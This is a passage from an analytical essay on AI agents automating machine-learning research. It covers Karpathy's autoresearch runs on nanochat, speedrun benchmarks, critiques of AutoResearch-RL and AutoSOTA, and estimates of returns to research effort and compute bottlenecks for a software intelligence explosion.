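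Some of the gain came from fixing oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a set of parameters without regularization. An agent that finds such mistakes is useful, but the gain from fixing each one can't be repeated.

For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small GPT as fast as possible. The time fell to 1.65 hours. He wrote on Hacker News that the agent mostly did more tuning but also tried new architecture changes, some of which helped. One was a "smear gate", which mixes some of the previous token's vector into each token. The agent built and tested these changes itself, but it drew at least partly on people's earlier work.

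nanochat's public leaderboard puts both rounds in context. The table combines its early entries with the times from Karpathy's experiments. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, identifies the entry just before autoresearch as a switch to a dataset from NVIDIA.

| Change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Speedup over the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, January 2026 | 3.04 | |
| 8-bit numbers and a slightly larger model | 2.91 | 1.04 |
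| Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05 |
| NVIDIA's dataset | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| Autoresearch, round 1 | 1.80 | 1.12 |
| Autoresearch, round 2 | 1.65 | 1.09 |

Each round of autoresearch sped up training more than either of Karpathy's earlier changes to the model and recipe. But the two rounds together made training 1.22 times as fast, while changing the dataset alone made it 1.37 times as fast. This fits Patel and Han's finding that better data has helped small models more than better model designs have.

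### Do settings from short runs hold up?

A five-minute test can favor settings that only suit five-minute runs. Garry's List shows a chart from another autoresearch run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. One of the first halved the batch size from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens to allow more updates in the same time. On the leaderboard, where training takes hours, Karpathy got a faster run by raising the batch size to a million tokens. The best batch size depends on the length of the run, and a developer who copied the agent's setting into a long run could easily make it slower.

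To prevent this kind of overfitting, the leaderboard counts a record only if the change is general enough to work at different depths, according to Mintlify's guide to the project. Round 1 met a reasonable version of this test. nanochat makes deeper models proportionally wider, so doubling the depth gives the layers about eight times as many parameters.

The largest models take far more computation to train. Eight H100 chips at full 8-bit speed could do at most 9.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 1.65 hours, while training DeepSeek-V3 took 35,000 times as many. Nobody has published a test of autoresearch's changes anywhere near that scale.

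### What agents do well in speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind modded-nanogpt, is a useful test of AI agents because people have repeatedly improved the same training script and published their methods. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses it to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. In 2025, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tested whether agents could reproduce records from the speedrun, and they struggled even with detailed hints about what the record holders had changed.

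Later agents are much better at running experiments, but new ideas are still a weakness. Prime Intellect let agents compete on a track whose rules fix the model, its architecture and the data. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at searching for optimizers, adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with anything new and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

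This resembles Karpathy's second round, where the agent did better when it could draw on human ideas. An agent's progress in a public speedrun therefore also partly measures how quickly people publish improvements. To test independent discovery, researchers would have to give agents a training script without access to records for similar scripts.

### Does autoresearch converge to the best possible result?

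Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) claim in *AutoResearch-RL* to have improved on Karpathy's system. They train the agent itself by reinforcement learning on the results of its edits, and claim that their loop "provably converges to the minimum achievable" loss.

The proof sketch supports a much weaker claim. The loop always keeps the best result so far, so the best loss can never rise. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must converge to some value, but that value need not be the minimum. The same is true of any search that keeps its best result, including random guessing.

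Jain and colleagues also assume that every experiment has at least some fixed chance of beating the current best, but this doesn't guarantee that the search approaches the best possible design, because the improvements can shrink. Suppose the first improvement lowers the loss by 0.1 and each later one lowers it by half as much as the one before. The search keeps improving forever but never lowers the loss by more than 0.2 in total, even if a design exists that would lower it by 0.5.

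Another problem is that all the networks in the experiments scored very poorly. The trained agent reached 2.681 bits per byte, a measure of loss, compared with 2.734 for an untrained agent and 2.791 for random search. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so random guessing takes 12 bits per token. If a token averages three to four bytes, the best network needed 8 to 11 bits per token, so it had hardly learned to predict text. The agents may rank differently on networks that work properly.

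The paper has other inconsistencies. The abstract mentions about 300 experiments in one night, while the results list 101. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, although Anthropic has not released that model's weights. The results are very weak evidence until someone else reproduces them.

### Improving published models automatically

In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried automated improvement on a much wider range of models. Their system starts from a published AI paper, finds its code and data, repairs the code until it runs, and reproduces the main result. It then tries changes to raise the score. Eight agents share the work, and one of them checks for gains that are invalid, for example because test answers leaked into training.

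The system beat the original result for 105 papers, by nearly 10 percent on average, and took about five hours per paper. The papers cover language, images, time series and other fields. Li and colleagues report that some of the improvements changed the model's structure as well as its settings. Researchers spend much of their work getting unfamiliar research code to run, so automating this is valuable even if it leads to no discoveries.

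The average gain is harder to interpret, because 10 percent means different things on different tests. A 10 percent gain could raise accuracy from 50 to 55 percent, which may be easy, or from 90 to 99 percent, which removes nine tenths of the errors. The system also selects changes using the same test that measures the gain, so some of the gain may come from trying many changes on one test. Google avoided this problem by testing AlphaEvolve's tile rule on matrix shapes not used in the search.

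Academic researchers usually stop tuning once their method beats the competition, so their models are often easy to improve. Developers of the largest language models have much stronger reasons to find such improvements before an expensive training run. AutoSOTA's average is therefore a poor guide to how much agents could save them.

### Which gains last, and what do they mean for the architecture?

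A faster kernel speeds up training runs of any size, but only until the hardware changes. New chips need new code, and agents can now write some of it in days. This helps developers use each generation of chips well, but the gains don't accumulate across generations, because code can't exceed each chip's peak speed.

A faster kernel, such as Flash Attention, leaves the network unchanged, so it is not evidence about whether the transformer is optimal. But faster kernels could help competing architectures. Researchers neglected DeltaNet until 2024 because it lacked efficient software. If agents can write good kernels for unusual designs within days, researchers will neglect fewer designs for that reason.

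Tuning more directly affects comparisons between architectures. Autoresearch's first round made an ordinary transformer train 1.12 times as fast, and Kimi Linear's entire measured advantage over full attention was a compute-equivalent gain of 1.16. These aren't quite the same measure, but an agent that spent two days tuning one design and none tuning the other could clearly change which one looks better. Agents also make it practical to correct for this by giving every design the same number of tuning experiments.

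Autoresearch's small gains are some evidence that the transformer is close to a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the current design and recipe can't improve it much. The agent tried hundreds of such changes on a model that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, and found no single large gain. But it kept a change only if the loss improved within a five-minute training run. A very different architecture that needed several changes at once, or a larger budget to show its advantage, would have failed that test.

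## Could automated research find large further gains?

The agents in the last two sections mostly found small improvements. AI companies could run far more of these agents. Each gain in efficiency also lets the same chips run more agents to look for the next gain. How much this would improve architectures and learning methods depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out and how much computing it takes to test them.

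### The returns to research effort

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research could start a software intelligence explosion. These systems would improve AI software, the better software would do research faster, and progress would keep accelerating without new chips.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. As Epoch AI explains, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

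Suppose agents do all the research, and the number of agents that a fixed set of chips can run is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but there are 2ʳ times as many agents to do it. It therefore takes 2/2ʳ times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

| Returns | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total months | Efficiency gain |
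|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 | 4 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 16 times |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.4, 10.9, 10.4 | 45 | 19 times |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 | 256 times |

When returns are above 1, each step takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. Each step takes longer when returns are below 1, but the gains can still be large. For example, returns of 0.5 would make AI four times as efficient in about seven years. In either case, returns must eventually fall to zero as a design approaches the best possible one.

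### How high are the returns?

Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The computing needed for a fixed set of tasks fell about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate is the logarithm of the first number, 0.92, divided by the logarithm of the second, 0.86.

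Returns above 1 are not enough if agents lack an essential skill. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model's second condition is therefore that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations draw uncertain inputs from wide ranges, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so this figure isn't a forecast.

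These estimates cover all software progress, including better data, so they are a poor guide to architecture. Patel and Han's experiment allows a rough estimate for models alone, because it found a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs and training recipes over six years, or 1.24-fold a year. If research effort grew as fast as the staff numbers in Tadepalli's estimate, the returns were only about 0.25. A further tenfold gain would then require almost 9,000 times as much research as people have done so far, compared with less than nine times as much at returns of 1.07.

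The figure of 0.25 is probably too low for the largest models, because Patel and Han's small runs miss gains that appear only at scale. A smooth formula also fits badly if architectures improve through rare jumps, like the one from LSTMs to transformers. A search could then fail thousands of times before finding a gain far larger than the formula predicts.

### What agents could look for

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI agents could greatly improve learning efficiency by searching on a massive scale for a method that learns from as little data as people do. The agents could develop the method on coding and mathematics problems, then check whether it also works for very different tasks, such as learning a video game or specialized accounting software.

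A method that passed these checks would probably work elsewhere, because learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, mastered both games with the same algorithm. The transformer, which Google developed for text, now also processes images and sound.

This is a good argument that agents could recognize a better learner, but a weaker argument that they would find one. According to the essay, nobody knows how much the data efficiency of language models has improved, and it is unclear whether training from scratch will match the data efficiency of people. The essay still says AI will probably match it through a combination of methods, including models that learn from what they read while in use and models that generate their own practice material.

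Better data may be an easier target. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent can filter a collection of text in a new way, train a model on the result and see whether it does better. Data brought larger gains than model design in Patel and Han's small runs, so automated work on data could bring large gains even if the architecture stays the same.

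However, Forethought expects these gains to become harder to achieve. Filtering can only select the best of what people have already written. To go further, AI has to create material better than any that exists, which takes more time and computing than filtering.

A new architecture would have a disadvantage that the essay calls the "paradigm tax". Language models are good at working with the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that deal with it. No comparable material would exist for its successor, so agents might be much worse at improving the new design than the old one. They could write their own training material, but that takes computing power, so a company might avoid a promising design.

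### Does linear progress need exponential resources?

Dettmers rejects the idea of a runaway loop because he thinks linear progress needs exponential resources in every field. He argues that physical resources take up space, so bringing more of them together becomes increasingly hard, and that ideas within a field overlap, so each new one adds less. An idea that refines an earlier one can only improve on it so much, however creative it is. His main example is physics, where individuals once made major discoveries but experiments now cost billions of dollars and mostly rule out theories.

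Even if this rule is true, its consequences depend on how one measures progress. Suppose one step of progress is a doubling of efficiency, and each step takes twice as much total research as the one before. This fits the rule, and the returns are exactly 1. The number of agents also doubles with every step, so the loop itself supplies the exponentially growing resources.

But suppose each step adds only a fixed amount, so that efficiency rises from 1 to 2 to 3 while total research rises from 1 to 10 to 100. The returns then fall from 0.30 in the first step to 0.18 in the second, and the loop dies out. Dettmers doesn't specify which kind of progress he means. Efficiency has so far grown by a roughly constant factor each year, which is closer to the first case, but the number of researchers has also grown exponentially.

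His point about overlapping ideas is more convincing. It matches Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's newer parts achieve much less together than you would expect from their separate gains. This is a good reason to expect little from thousands of further refinements, but it doesn't apply to a design that solves a different problem or removes a limit that all the refinements share.

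### How many ideas can a fixed budget test?

Suppose a company gives its agents as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how many designs the agents could train at different sizes, using 20 training tokens per parameter. It also includes the hypothetical design from earlier, which is a tenth as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁷ FLOP but has a better scaling exponent.

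| Compute per trial | Parameters | Number of trials | Compute-equivalent gain of the imaginary design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 90 million | 3.3 million | 0.19 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 900 million | 33,000 | 0.69 |
| 10²² FLOP | 9 billion | 330 | 2.5 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 170 billion | 1 | 13 |

The agents could test millions of ideas with trials of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but they would reject this one because its gain is still below 1 at that scale. They would recognize it as a major improvement in trials of 10²² FLOP, but could then test only 330 ideas. If one idea in 10,000 were this good, they would have about a 3 percent chance of testing one.

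Small tests can also make a design look too good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don’t look good at large scale". Other methods look bad at small scale but help at large scale. For example, training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it is very important for today's models.

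Agents could do much better by searching in stages. They could first train each design at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per design. Half of the budget would cover about 150,000 designs, including about 15 of the good ones. The good designs would have gains of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.36 at the three scales, so agents could see from the trend that they were promising long before they overtook the transformer. The other half of the budget could test the 165 most promising designs at 10²² FLOP.

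This plan assumes that trends in small runs continue in large ones, and it works only for differences much bigger than the one between Kimi Linear and full attention. Among 150,000 designs, many would show a promising trend by chance. The agents would also need 150,000 different ideas, but most of ASI-Arch's finalists recombined familiar parts.

Learning from less text is easier to study at small scale, because 100 million tokens is close to the amount people learn from. A one-hour run in Q Labs' Slowrun contest takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chip speed DeepSeek reached, so the same budget would cover about 330,000 such runs. Researchers would still have to show that a method that worked at this size also works on the trillions of tokens that large models use.

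### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

With a fixed number of chips, a larger workforce of agents could design experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, or most of the agents could sit waiting for computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which is more likely from how AI companies have divided their spending between staff and computing.

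They used the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. When the elasticity is above 1, research labor can largely replace computing. When it is zero, adding research labor is useless without more computing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity depended entirely on how they measured computing. When they measured it in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, because FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of them per employee. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing.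 A software intelligence explosion is plausible if the elasticity is 2.58. If it is near zero, an explosion would require that progress could already accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate near zero has weak support. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs.

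Eth and Davidson argue that there may be ways around computing bottlenecks. For instance, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful by the same factor. If experiments have to grow by that factor too, a company can't run more of them than before.

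Agents could still get more out of each chip if they learned to extrapolate from smaller runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of useful experiments as

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

where x is 1,000 if results from runs a thousandth of full size are reliable. A constant x doesn't change their conclusions. But if agents could rely on runs a ten-thousandth of full size, they would have ten times as many useful experiments without any new chips.

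Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Nobody has measured how well AI can predict the behavior of an untested architecture in a run thousands of times larger, which is a different skill.

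### Improvements that need larger training runs

Even a successful search might find improvements that a company can't use, because some only pay off in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute.

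Forethought accepts that this problem could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, although it expects one to overcome shortages of data. If software progress would be half as fast without growing training runs, the returns are also half as large. That would reduce Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 0.54, and even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95.

One reply is that past research favored large-scale methods because budgets kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for improvements that work within it. Kim and colleagues similarly fixed the amount of text and found ways to learn more from it.

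Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, thinks large gains at constant training compute are possible but probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. The failure to find them so far, like the plateau since 2017, is better evidence about small changes to the transformer than about unusual designs, which few researchers have had the time and compute to tune well.

### How much research can current systems do?

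Most evidence on current systems comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic's models helped with the rating, and outsiders can't check the ratings because the company publishes only the totals.

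Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If that work took no time and the other 74 percent went at its old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require automating at least half of the work.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". By the company's own measurements, the system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

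Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents now struggle less with writing code and running experiments than with deciding what to test and what the results mean.

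METR (2026) also compares agents and people by cost in the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimates very roughly that people need $2,500 of labor for each further 1 percent improvement. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become a better investment than agents. For example, if an agent finds a 2 percent improvement for $1,000 and then stops improving, the horizon is about $5,000, because people could achieve the same improvement for that amount and would make further gains with more money.

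Cunningham and colleagues describe preliminary METR results in which agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This pattern comes from a single run. The study also tests agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool, as The Decoder notes. Researchers and agents working together could do better than either alone.

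If agents stop improving after a few thousand dollars of spending, running a million of them on the same problem would mostly produce the same ideas. A more capable model might get further, so the value of the loop depends on how much each new model improves research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point made AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If that entire gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power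 is about 4.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain, because it assumes returns of exactly 1. With returns of 1.89, it would fall to about 8 percent, slightly below the estimate of 9 percent. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, although the central estimates so far suggest there isn't one.

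Such an acceleration might also benefit architecture less than other areas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as faster inference, and less with new architectures, which take much more. Progress could then come in spurts, with agents quickly using up the improvements that are easy to test and slowing down when the remaining ones require large training runs. To find a successor to the transformer, agents would first need a reliable way to tell from small runs which designs are worth testing in a large one.
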